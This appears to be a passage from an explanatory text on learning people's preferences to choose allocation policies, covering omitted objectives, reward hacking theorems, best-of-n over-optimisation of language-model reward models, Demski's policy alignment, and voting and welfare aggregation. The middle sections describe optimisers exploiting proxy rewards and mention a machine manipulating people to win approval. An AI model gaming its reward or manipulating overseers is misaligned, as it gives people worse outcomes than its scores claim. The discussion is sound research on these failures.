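A loop can end with a set of policies for people to choose from. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots with several teachers who want different things. The teachers compare short clips of behaviour, and the computer learns a separate reward function for each teacher. It then trains policies that weight the teachers differently, and repeats the questions and the training. Each person with a stake in the result picks a policy from the final set.

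In LEMUR, the clips in every round come from an exploration phase before the main training. Further rounds of questions give the computer more data, but they don't let the teachers react to the policies it has just trained. That could cause trouble if the early clips contain little good behaviour, as in the pothole task. Adikari and colleagues chose these clips because they cover a broad range of behaviour. In their tests, the trained policies came closer than those of rival methods to policies trained on the true rewards, though most of the teachers were scripted.

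As a loop improves its policies, people face harder choices, because the easy improvements come first. Some may want to answer that neither option is better overall. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* allows this answer and distinguishes it from "equally good". It proves that fitting any sensible model of these answers is a non-convex problem when there are two or more objectives.

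"Incomparable" should be the most likely answer when one policy is far better on survival and far worse on equal access, and also when those advantages are reversed. Halfway between these two cases the policies are the same, so the most likely answer should be "equally good". The fit can therefore have several local optima, and an algorithm that improves its estimate step by step may settle on the wrong one. An agency that wants to record conflict between objectives has to give up some of the guarantees that come with linear weights.

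### What an agency pays for the loop

Alternating between asking and searching requires people to remain available. Three rounds of questions with a search in between could mean three committee meetings, and members might change their minds or leave between meetings. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that if the first batch of policies is varied, one session of questions after an initial search would capture most of the gain.

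Alternating also means that people may have to wait for computation between questions. PASTEL took about five minutes for 20 questions on a very simple task. In the heart study, each new policy would have required another round of training, so an official could not have seen one after every answer. Preparing a pool of policies in advance removes the wait, but the questions may then involve policies less similar to the final choice.

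Officials can inspect real options before the search ends if the method includes them in its questions. Benabbou and Perny's gambles don't show officials real options, and Lin and colleagues' method may ask about hypothetical results until the last step. An agency that wants early objections from doctors or patients should ask about actual policies, even if hypothetical profiles would be slightly more informative.

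The loop also collects information mainly about the policies available now, so its low regret, like that of a menu, may not carry over when new policies become available. If the agency in the quarter-disc example had accepted a regret of 0.025, it would have stopped after the first answer, knowing only that w₁ was at least two-thirds.

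## What happens when the utility function leaves something out

Small errors in the weights on the right objectives cost little. Leaving out an objective altogether is a bigger mistake, and more questions about the remaining objectives do nothing to correct it. The argument that this makes policy search dangerous has four premises:

1. The learned utility function omits or mismeasures something people care about.
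2. Some policies score higher on that function by giving up what it doesn't count.
3. A search looks for the highest score, so it favours those policies.
4. A wider search can reach more of them.

If all four hold, a powerful search can end with a policy that looks best on the agency's own figures but is worse than an ordinary one from a list.

Writing down everything that matters is hard. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing objectives for AI systems to drafting contracts, because in both cases people must turn their goals into something others can carry out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give three reasons why objectives are incomplete: designers make mistakes, some things people value are hard to measure, and adding each objective costs money. The heart study's six objectives, for example, include nothing about quality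 of life after a transplant. Its linear model predicted about 80% of people's clear choices between further profiles, but every question showed the same six objectives, so the test could not reveal a missing one.

### A search that ignores one objective

Suppose a transplant policy has three objectives: survival, equal access and quality of life. The feasible set is the part of the unit ball with no negative coordinates. A person's true weights are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), but the agency never asked about quality of life, so its utility function is only 0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂.

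| Policy | Profile | Utility the agency counts | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search result | (0.894, 0.447, 0) | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| Policy from a menu | (0.6, 0.6, 0.52) | 0.360 | 0.568 |
| Best feasible policy | (0.667, 0.333, 0.667) | 0.333 | 0.600 |

The agency's formula ranks the three policies in exactly the wrong order. Yet optimising it isn't harmful from the start. Suppose the search begins at a policy with a quality of life of 0.9 and gradually trades this away for survival and equal access:

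| Quality of life | Utility the agency counts | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.195 | 0.555 |
| 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| 0.4 | 0.410 | 0.570 |
| 0.2 | 0.438 | 0.518 |
| 0 | 0.447 | 0.447 |

The early steps help because quality of life had been favored over everything else more than this person would want. The last step is the worst because it lowers true utility by 0.071 while the agency's figures rise by 0.009.

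Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the general case. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes. They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, and score higher.

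They also show when the loss has no limit. Roughly, this happens if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and if the missing attributes can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are one cause, because each further gain in a counted attribute is worth less but still needs resources taken from elsewhere.

In one example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a system recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a true utility of 20. If the designers count only revenue and engagement, and the other two can fall to zero but no further, the system ends with about 7.1 of each counted attribute and a true utility of about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every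 pair of attributes as the objective, starting from high diversity and well-being, and each time true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

The damage in an allocation problem may be smaller, because survival rates cannot fall below zero and the available policies may limit how far one outcome can be traded for another. The greedy heart policy pursued predicted life years and ignored the other five objectives. In the simulation, only two of those five, travel and the transplant rate for hard-to-match patients, came out worse than under current policy. An omitted objective may worsen little if it tends to improve along with those in the utility function, but an agency can't check this for an objective it doesn't measure.

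### A menu can have the same fault

The menu policy in the example does well because nobody designed it to maximise the agency's incomplete formula. A doctor who drafts a policy by hand will usually keep quality of life tolerable even if nobody lists it as an objective.

An optimiser won't do that. If the agency builds its menu by optimising different weightings of survival and equal access, it might list (0.966, 0.259, 0), (0.707, 0.707, 0) and (0.259, 0.966, 0). The best of these is worth 0.438 to the person in the example, slightly less than the search result. The housing study generated all 25 of its candidates this way, from 17 attributes that did not include how long people wait for a home.

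Even a good menu doesn't help if the agency uses the incomplete formula to choose from it. Suppose the menu also contains (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). The agency scores this policy at 0.44 and (0.6, 0.6, 0.52) at 0.36, so it picks the new one, whose true utility is only 0.48.

People can't reject a harm that nobody shows them. If the agency shows only survival and equal access, the person in the example prefers the search result to the menu policy (0.6, 0.6, 0.52), by 0.447 to 0.360. If the agency also shows quality of life, the same person prefers the menu policy, by 0.568 to 0.447. The protection comes from people who know about more than the listed objectives and review the policies before anyone adopts one. A short list of policies makes this review easier but doesn't ensure that it happens.

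### The theorem on reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an imperfect objective could never mislead an optimiser. They work with Markov decision processes that have finitely many situations and actions. A *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each situation, and the value of a policy π is

J(π) = sum over s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a),

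where F(s, a) is how often the policy is expected to take action a in situation s, with later occasions counting for less. This has the same form as a linear utility, with rewards as the weights and these *visit counts* as a very long outcome profile.

Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

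Otherwise they are unhackable, so improving a policy by one measure never makes it worse by the other. Two cases are uninteresting: a *trivial* reward function gives every policy in the set the same value, and *equivalent* reward functions rank all the policies in the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove two results about the rest:

- **Finite sets.** For any reward function R₁ and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, there is a non-trivial R₂ such that R₁ and R₂ are unhackable but not equivalent.
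- **All stochastic policies.** If two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable relative to the set of all policies that may choose their actions at random, they are equivalent.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the original theorem by adding the condition about the line. The original required only that two of the policies have different visit counts. If all the visit counts lie on one line, a reward function can only rank the policies in order along the line, in reverse order, or all equally. Two points always lie on a line, so a non-trivial proxy ranks two unequal policies either correctly or in reverse.

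Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. It can clean or skip each room, so it has eight policies. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and bedroom, the owner's true reward function and the robot's are unhackable. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

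The safe version is no longer safe when the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and cleans nothing else, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. If only the attic and bedroom are rewarded, the first policy scores 0.5 and the second 0.4, but the owner gets 0.5 from the first and 1.4 from the second.

The difference arises because both utility functions are linear. In the transplant example, a step of (0.1, 0, −0.2) from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) raises the utility the agency counts by 0.04 and lowers the true utility by 0.04. Whenever two weight vectors point in different directions, some step raises one total and lowers the other. If the set contains a policy that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set, a short enough step of this kind leads to another policy in the set, and the two functions rank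 the pair in opposite ways. A finite set may contain no such pair because it leaves out most nearby policies.

The result for stochastic policies applies to any set that contains such a region, however small. Skalse and colleagues show that this includes the set of all policies that score within a fixed distance of the best, so an agency can't avoid the problem by considering only policies that score well.

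The finite-set theorem proves that some safe but imperfect objective exists, but the one an agency learned from people's answers may be different. The two-policy menu of (0.6, 0.6, 0.52) and (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) is finite, and the agency's formula still ranks it the wrong way round. A longer list has many more pairs that could be reversed. Unhackable objectives also allow ties, so the robot with rewards for the attic and bedroom may leave the kitchen dirty. The theorem does not distinguish menus from searches, since a search over policies that never act at random also covers a finite set, though perhaps an enormous one.

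A hackable utility function won't necessarily cause harm. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because the two policies that the proxy and the true utility function rank in opposite orders may include one that no optimiser would find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a way to solve climate change, even if its owner would prefer that.

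Errors in a simulator lead to the same kind of reversal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that two simulators that rank policies differently, neither of them trivially, must reverse at least one pair if the set of policies has room to move in every direction. It also limits the size of the reversals. Suppose each step of a process is worth between 0 and 1, the probabilities in the simulator are off by at most δ, and the planning horizon is h steps. The value of any policy is then off by at most

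h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

With δ = 0.001, that is 0.09 out of 10 over a horizon of 10 steps and 9 out of 100 over a horizon of 100. An agency that judges policies over a long period therefore needs a much more accurate simulator.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

The closest experimental evidence comes from language models. Developers train a *reward model* on comparisons between answers and use it as a utility function to score new answers. When they optimise too hard for its score, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers levels off and then falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds this pattern in training with a reward model, in training directly on comparisons, and in selection among finished answers.

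In that last method, *best-of-n*, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest reward model score is selected. With n = 10 this is a choice from a short list, and with n = 10,000 it is closer to a search. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that results improve at first as n grows, while the reward model is a good guide, then get worse when n is large enough that the list includes unusual answers the reward model has not learned to score accurately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise warns that a larger n may make it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

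A low average error does not prevent this. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score, and the reward model judges all the others perfectly. On a scale from 0 to 1, its mean squared error is only 0.001. The chance of picking a worthless answer still grows quickly with n:

| Answers on the list (n) | Chance of picking a worthless answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
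| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. If the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers is ε, the upper bound on regret has one term that shrinks as n grows, because a longer list is more likely to contain a good answer, and another that grows like ε√n. They also construct cases in which regret grows at that rate. Even with the best choice of n, regret can be of order ε^(2/3), while a better algorithm achieves order ε. For ε = 0.01, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. In their tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's score stayed high.

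More comparisons delay the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used the smaller models to pick the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. The highest true reward reached at any n grew roughly like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root is only 40% larger for 300,000 comparisons than for 600.

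Their theory limits the average gain in true reward to

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K measures how far the selection departs from ordinary answers, and for best-of-n it is conventionally log n − 1 + 1/n. Once K passes the logarithm containing M, further selection has no information left to use. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in line with log(pM).

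The experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's results almost as well, and slightly better when the comparisons contained random errors. The rule also doesn't transfer directly to an allocation agency. The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. But a linear utility with six weights can apply what it learns from 40 answers to every possible profile, which is a great advantage if the function has the right form and includes everything that matters.

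Choosing from a list also requires less of a utility function than training does, because selection uses only the order of the scores, while training also depends on their size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can work less well for training than a less accurate one.

A learned utility function can also fail when it is reused. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can work for the policy trained alongside it and then fail to train a new policy from scratch. How badly it failed depended on the design of the reward model and the mix of behaviour in its data. An agency that wants to reuse its weights could test them the same way, by running a new search with them and checking the result with people.

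### The winner of a noisy ranking

Choosing from a menu can also go wrong when no objective is missing. If an agency ranks policies by noisy estimates, the top policy is probably there partly by luck. This error is called *selection bias*, and Aouad and colleagues trace the square-root pattern in best-of-n to earlier mathematical work on the subject.

Suppose all the policies are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the top estimate is too high by the following amounts:

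| Policies ranked | Average overestimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.028 |
| 25 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 | 0.162 |
| 10,000 | 0.193 |

Choosing from a list of 25 policies already produces half the bias of searching through 10,000. A real search may be less biased than its number of policies suggests, because similar policies share many of the same errors.

If every estimate is equally noisy, choosing the top one is still sensible, and the bias only makes the agency expect too much from it. If some estimates are noisier than others, the bias can also change which policy the agency chooses. Suppose an agency knows that its current policy is worth 0.50, and each new candidate is really worth 0.45 but has an error of the same size as before. With one candidate, the chance that it looks better than the current policy is 16%. With ten, the chance that at least one does is 82%, and with 25 it is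 nearly 99%. An agency with an ordinary number of new candidates would therefore almost always replace its current policy with a worse one.

An agency can correct for overestimating the winning policy by evaluating it again on new data, with a model that wasn't used to choose it. It can also shrink noisy estimates towards the average. If the true utilities vary as much as the errors do, only about half of a policy's apparent lead over the average is real.

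### Aligning on policies instead of utilities

In the essay *Policy Alignment*, Abram Demski argues that an AI system could go wrong even if it knew a person's utility function exactly. To choose a policy, the system also needs predictions of what each policy will do, which a utility function doesn't supply. The usual approach combines the person's values with the system's beliefs. Demski proposes that the system should instead choose the policy that the person would expect to turn out best, given their own values and beliefs.

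Choices don't reveal values and beliefs separately. Suppose a person rejects a policy because it might cause a disaster. They may think the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would mean a loss of 100, or a 10% chance and a loss of 10. The expected loss is 1 in both cases, so the person makes the same choices. Now suppose the first description is true but the machine learns the second. It still predicts the person's choices correctly, but if it then replaces the 10% with its own estimate of 1%, it puts the expected loss at 0.1, a tenth of the correct figure.

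Demski also considers a plan that the machine expects to go well and people expect to go badly, with no time to find out who is right. A machine that optimises human utility according to its own beliefs will carry out the plan, but one that follows Demski's rule won't, because people wouldn't want it to.

Critics replied that people's beliefs are often less accurate than the machine's. One commenter wrote that if a machine knew the winning lottery numbers and had no time to explain, it should buy the ticket even if its owner would object. Demski answered that people who trust the machine's record on such predictions would approve of a policy of buying, and that people with good reason to doubt it should not want the machine to act. The machine could also use any forecasting method that the person trusts more than their own judgement.

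A related objection is that a machine limited to what people prefer could never do better than they can. Demski replies that it could still search far more plans than a person could, scoring each one by that person's beliefs and values. The commenter who raised the lottery also pointed out that if the machine explains a plan to win approval, it can manipulate its target. Another commenter thought policies might be even easier to game than values. Demski concedes that the machine could misjudge what people believe and that people might be unable to understand its policies.

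These objections make the proposal hard to use as a complete design, but Demski has found a real gap in questions about outcome profiles, because they take the predictions as given. An official may agree with the weights in the heart study and still reject the optimised policy because they doubt its figures for life years. They can express that doubt if asked about the policy itself, but not if asked only about profiles. One commenter suggested a practical compromise in which the machine optimises human utility using its own beliefs, but asks for clarification when the result differs too much from what people would approve.

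### Constraints

A constraint can protect an objective that has no weight in the utility function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, and the utility function is correct for the other attributes, then any increase in that function is also an increase in true utility. In the transplant example, suppose the agency starts from (0.6, 0.6, 0.52) and requires quality of life to stay at 0.52. The search then finds (0.764, 0.382, 0.52), which is worth 0.590, compared with 0.568 for the menu policy and 0.447 for the unconstrained search.

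The result of the constrained search depends on where quality of life starts. If it had started at 0.1, the search would have reached only 0.485. The agency can also hold an attribute fixed only if it knows about it. Otherwise it would have to restrict every kind of change, including useful ones. Constraints suit harms that people can name but find hard to weigh against other goals. The heart simulation, for example, limited travel distance even for the greedy policy.

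An agency can also change the objective as it goes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this takes. In each round, the robot may change only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best state if each further increase in an attribute adds no more utility and takes no fewer resources than the last. From (0.6, 0.6, 0.52), quality of life has the highest sensitivity and equal access the lowest. One round of trading between them gives (0.6, 0.358, 0.716), with a utility of 0.598, nearly the best possible. But somebody has to notice that quality of life matters most at that point, which the agency in the example failed to do.

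### Limited search

In the example, the agency would have found the best policy by stopping the search when quality of life had fallen to 0.667. But the utility it counts rises smoothly past that point, so it can't tell from its own figures when to stop. Huang and colleagues raise the same problem with best-of-n, where it may be impossible to know in advance which n is too large.

Some methods use an estimate of the possible error to decide how far to optimise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the decline, and a training method that maximises the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain. Huang and colleagues limit how much the system can increase any answer's initial probability, so a rare answer with a very high score cannot dominate. Their guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows, but the system gives up some good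 but unusual answers, and someone still has to choose how cautious it should be.

An allocation agency could be cautious by searching only among policies close to the current one, or by choosing the simplest policy that achieves most of the estimated gain. The greedy and optimised heart policies had nearly the same utility, so an agency worried that the utility function leaves something out could reasonably ask which has the less surprising side effects.

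### Showing people the policy before adoption

Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a safe setting, then validating that policy before anyone uses it. An agency can do this by showing people the search result beside the current policy and the best one from a menu. The learned utility then no longer has to rank every policy correctly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a similarly narrow guarantee. Its repaired reward is unhackable relative to only two policies, the optimised one and a reference policy, so the optimised policy cannot score higher than the reference on the repaired reward while being worse on the true reward.

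The comparison has to include outcomes that the search did not use, or people will approve a policy without seeing what the utility function omitted. For a heart policy, these might be quality of life, results by region and diagnosis, and a sample of patients who would lose their place to someone else. Doctors and patients' groups should be able to ask for other figures, because the agency doesn't know what it has left out. If they object, the agency can add the missing objective, estimate one new weight and search again.

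Some harms will still go undetected, because a simulation cannot show an outcome that nobody recorded, and people may not notice a rare one. A trial in one region, or a gradual introduction with a set review date, can reveal such harms while the agency can still reverse the policy.

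## Combining the preferences of many people

Committee members and patients rarely agree on the weights, so an agency has to combine their preferences before it can adopt a policy. If the candidate policies are fixed, people can vote on them. Policy search requires a single objective, so the agency has to merge everyone's utility functions before it runs the optimiser.

### Votes and averages on the same example

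Suppose three people consider the earlier menu of A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1), and put weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on survival. The last column shows the profile a search would find using their average weights.

| Person | A | B | C | (0.707, 0.707) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival voter (0.9, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Middle voter (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
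| Access voter (0.1, 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Each person ranks a different policy first, so a vote for favourites ends in a three-way tie. In head-to-head votes, B beats both A and C by two to one. An option that wins every such vote against the others, as B does, is called a *Condorcet winner*.

The average weights are (0.5, 0.5), and a search with them finds (0.707, 0.707). That profile would also win a vote against A, B or C by two to one. The vote and the search give different results here only because the candidates did not include this better compromise.

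If someone removes B, the vote between A and C is tied, because the middle voter is indifferent and the other two disagree. A and C also have the same average utility, 0.5. Chance or the meeting's chair then decides, and either policy leaves one person with a utility of 0.1. Removing B from the menu does not affect the policy search.

Averaging people's weights gives outlying views more influence than voting does. Along the curved edge of the quarter disc, each person's utility falls steadily as the policy moves away from their favourite, so the favourite of the person with the median weight beats every other policy on the edge. If the three weights on survival were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, a vote over the whole edge would select (0.970, 0.243), the favourite of the person at 0.8. Averaging gives a weight of 0.6 and selects (0.832, 0.555), which is much better for the access voter, whose weight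 is 0.1.

People may also want a compromise that isn't on the list. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two policies for a self-driving car, one comfortable and one fast. In the example, 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy, but a majority prefers a half-and-half mixture to either. The mixture does acceptably on both criteria, which a vote between the two original policies could not reveal.

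### When majorities go round in a circle

A menu may have no Condorcet winner. Suppose there are three objectives and three people, each of whom cares about only one of them. For easy arithmetic, results here run from 0 to 3:

| Policy | Utility for person 1 | Utility for person 2 | Utility for person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = (3, 1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q = (2, 3, 1) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R = (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

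P beats Q because persons 1 and 3 prefer it, Q beats R because persons 1 and 2 do, and R beats P because persons 2 and 3 do. Whichever policy the group adopts, two of the three people prefer the same alternative. If the group votes in rounds, the order of the votes decides the result. A chair who wants R can put P against Q first, so that P wins and then loses to R.

Averaging doesn't settle the matter either, since every policy has an average utility of 2. Because the averages are tied, the agency loses no total utility by drawing lots. A lottery that gives each policy a one-third chance is what Bhatia and colleagues call a *von Neumann winner*. On average, a random voter prefers a policy drawn from this lottery to any fixed rival half the time, counting a policy as tied with itself.

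A search might find a policy that ends the cycle. If (2.1, 2.1, 2.1) is feasible, it has a higher average utility than P, Q or R and beats each of them by two votes to one. But a wider set of policies can also bring the cycle back. If (2.2, 2.2, 1.5) is feasible too, it beats (2.1, 2.1, 2.1) by two votes to one, although its average utility is lower.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that these difficulties are not peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

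- It produces a consistent ranking whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's order of x and y depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Voting rules therefore differ in which condition they violate. With three options, the *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last. Suppose three people rank the options x, y, z and two rank them y, z, x. Then y wins with seven points to six for x, although x beats both rivals head to head. If z drops out, x wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends that designers specify which properties matter in their application before they choose a rule.

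Despite Arrow's theorem, a vote can still produce a clear majority winner, as it did on the menu of A, B and C. Utility functions can also still be merged, because Arrow's conditions allow only rankings as input, while an average of utilities also uses how much each person prefers one policy to another. As with a single person's utility function, adding or removing z cannot change the order of x and y, as long as the utility scales stay fixed.

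To use that extra information, the agency has to compare one person's utility with another's. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists which rules remain under each assumption about comparability, if the rule also has to treat everyone alike and meet conditions like Arrow's:

| What the agency can compare between people | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Gains and losses | Total utility |
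| Levels of utility | Utility of the worst-off or best-off person |
| Gains, losses and levels | Any of the above |
| Ratios of utility | The family of power means, including all of the above |

### Averaging weights needs a common scale

If person i has weights wᵢ, the average utility of a profile x among m people is

(w₁·x + … + w_m·x)/m = w̄·x,

where w̄ is the average of the weight vectors. Maximising w̄·x is therefore the same as maximising total utility. Zilberstein and colleagues give this as a reason for averaging in the heart study. Averaging also preserves accuracy, since if every person's estimated weights are within ε of the truth, the average is too.

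But the sum is meaningful only after the agency has put everyone's utility on a common scale. Doubling all of one person's weights changes none of their answers, but it doubles their influence on the average. Suppose one person has weights (1, 0) and another has (0.5, 0.5). Their average is (0.75, 0.25), a ratio of 3 to 1. If the agency first rescales both vectors to length one, the second person's weights become (0.707, 0.707) and the average is (0.854, 0.354), a ratio of 2.4 to 1.

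The two results are about 4 degrees apart, more than the heart algorithm's target error of roughly 3 degrees. The choice of scale can also change which policy wins. If the second person's weights are (0.35, 0.65) instead, scaling each person's weights to sum to one before averaging makes A the best policy on the menu, by 0.675 to 0.665, while scaling them to length one makes B the best, by 0.794 to 0.737.

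Weights that sum to one give more influence to people who care about a single objective, because their vectors are longer than those of people who spread their weight. Weight vectors of length one seem fairer on the quarter disc, where they make everyone's best profile worth 1, but with a real feasible set some people's best profiles would be worth more than others'. Zilberstein and colleagues note that the group has to use one common normalisation and that either would work. People's answers to the comparisons can't determine which normalisation is right.

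### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. He assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries, and the group's, satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If the utilities are linear, the group's weights are a weighted sum of the members' weights.

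The theorem doesn't determine how much each member should count. Its assumptions allow a sum that counts the survival voter nine times as much as the access voter, as well as one that counts them equally. Treating people equally is an extra requirement, and it has no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as the same amount of utility for different people. Critics object that no evidence can settle this, because people's preferences between profiles don't show whether one person's loss would be greater than another's.

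This objection is stronger when utilities measure people's own welfare. The participants in the heart study were judging policies for others, so their weights are closer to opinions about the public good. An agency can scale these opinions so that each has a similar say, as in a vote, without claiming to have measured anyone's happiness. It should still check whether another reasonable scale would lead to a different policy.

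Other critics reject the assumption that the group should maximise expected utility. Suppose policy X gives one person a utility of 1 and another 0, and policy Y does the reverse. Under Harsanyi's assumptions with equal weights, tossing a coin between the policies is as good as choosing X. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance.

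### Medians and societal trade-offs

An agency can combine people's trade-offs directly instead of adding their utilities. In *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015) imagine asking people how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as using one gallon of gasoline, and taking the median answer. The median limits any one person's influence, and the agency doesn't have to compare utilities between people.

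With three activities, however, medians can contradict each other:

| Person | Gallons of gasoline per acre of forest cleared | Bags of trash per gallon of gasoline | Bags of trash per acre of forest cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each person is consistent, but the medians imply that an acre is as bad as 400 bags and also as bad as 300. A policy search can't use weights that contradict each other.

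In *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016) look for the consistent set of trade-offs closest to everyone's answers. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the best set is 200, 1.5 and 300. But measuring forest in much smaller units changes the trade-off between gasoline and trash from 1.5 to 2, even though that trade-off doesn't involve forest. This happens because the large numbers no longer dominate the sum.

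The remedy is to add up differences between logarithms:

|log t − log t₁| + |log t − log t₂| + …

A change of units adds the same constant to every logarithm, so the constant cancels out. Conitzer and colleagues also require the rule to add up disagreements separately over people and over pairs of activities. They show that the only such rules that always select the median for two activities are distances of this general type. The logarithmic version can still leave ties. In the table above, (200, 1.5, 300) and (200, 2, 400) fit the answers equally well, so the agency would need a further rule to choose between them.

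The result also depends on how designers divide up the objectives. *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* gives an example in which a gallon of gasoline contributes one unit to global warming and one to energy dependence. Three people value these harms, in bags of trash, at (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). The median for each harm is 1, so a gallon counts as 2 bags. If the three people instead value the gallon as a whole, their answers are 3, 3 and 2, and the median is 3. Averages give 2.67 either way, which helps an agency that might split an objective such as access to transplants into several parts.

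### Protecting minorities

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) showed that averaging weights can shut out a minority. In the worst case, described by Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues in *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), 60% of people have one weight vector and 40% have its exact opposite. The average then points the same way as the majority's vector, so a ranking based on it orders every pair of options as the majority would and contradicts the minority each time.

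They propose the *angular mean*, the direction with the smallest total squared angle to everyone's weights. In this case it lies 72 degrees from the majority's weights and 108 degrees from the minority's. If differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, two people disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between their weights divided by 180 degrees. The majority therefore agrees with the resulting ranking on 60% of pairs, and the minority on 40%. Baharav and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption, every group agrees with the ranking on a share of pairs at least as large as its share of the population.

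They tested the method on preferences that other researchers had collected about self-driving cars, kidney patients and food donations. People's weights were similar enough that averages, medians and the angular mean gave almost the same results. They then kept only the two features that divided people most. For the 404 participants in the kidney data, the average gave the worst-served person 0.3 times their proportional share, and the angular mean gave them 3.3 times. But a proportional share here is only 1 in 404, so even under the angular mean, that person agreed with the ranking on fewer than 1% of pairs.

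The guarantee is less helpful for choosing a policy. If everyone wants more of each objective, no two people's weights are more than 90 degrees apart, so any merged weights agree with each person on at least half of all pairs whose differences point in random directions. But policies on a Pareto front differ in particular directions, and the merged weights can disagree with the minority on every pair. Take the earlier flat front from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and suppose 60% of people have weights (0.9, 0.1) and 40% have (0.1, 0.9). The average and the angular mean both select (1, 0), as would a majority vote, and that policy is worth 0.1 to the minority.

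As before, no weights single out a compromise on this front, so protecting the minority requires a *social welfare function* that isn't a weighted sum. Such a function turns the utilities of all the people into one number:

| Welfare function | Policy it selects | Utility for the majority | Utility for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Geometric mean | (0.625, 0.375) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
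| Utility of the worst-off person | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

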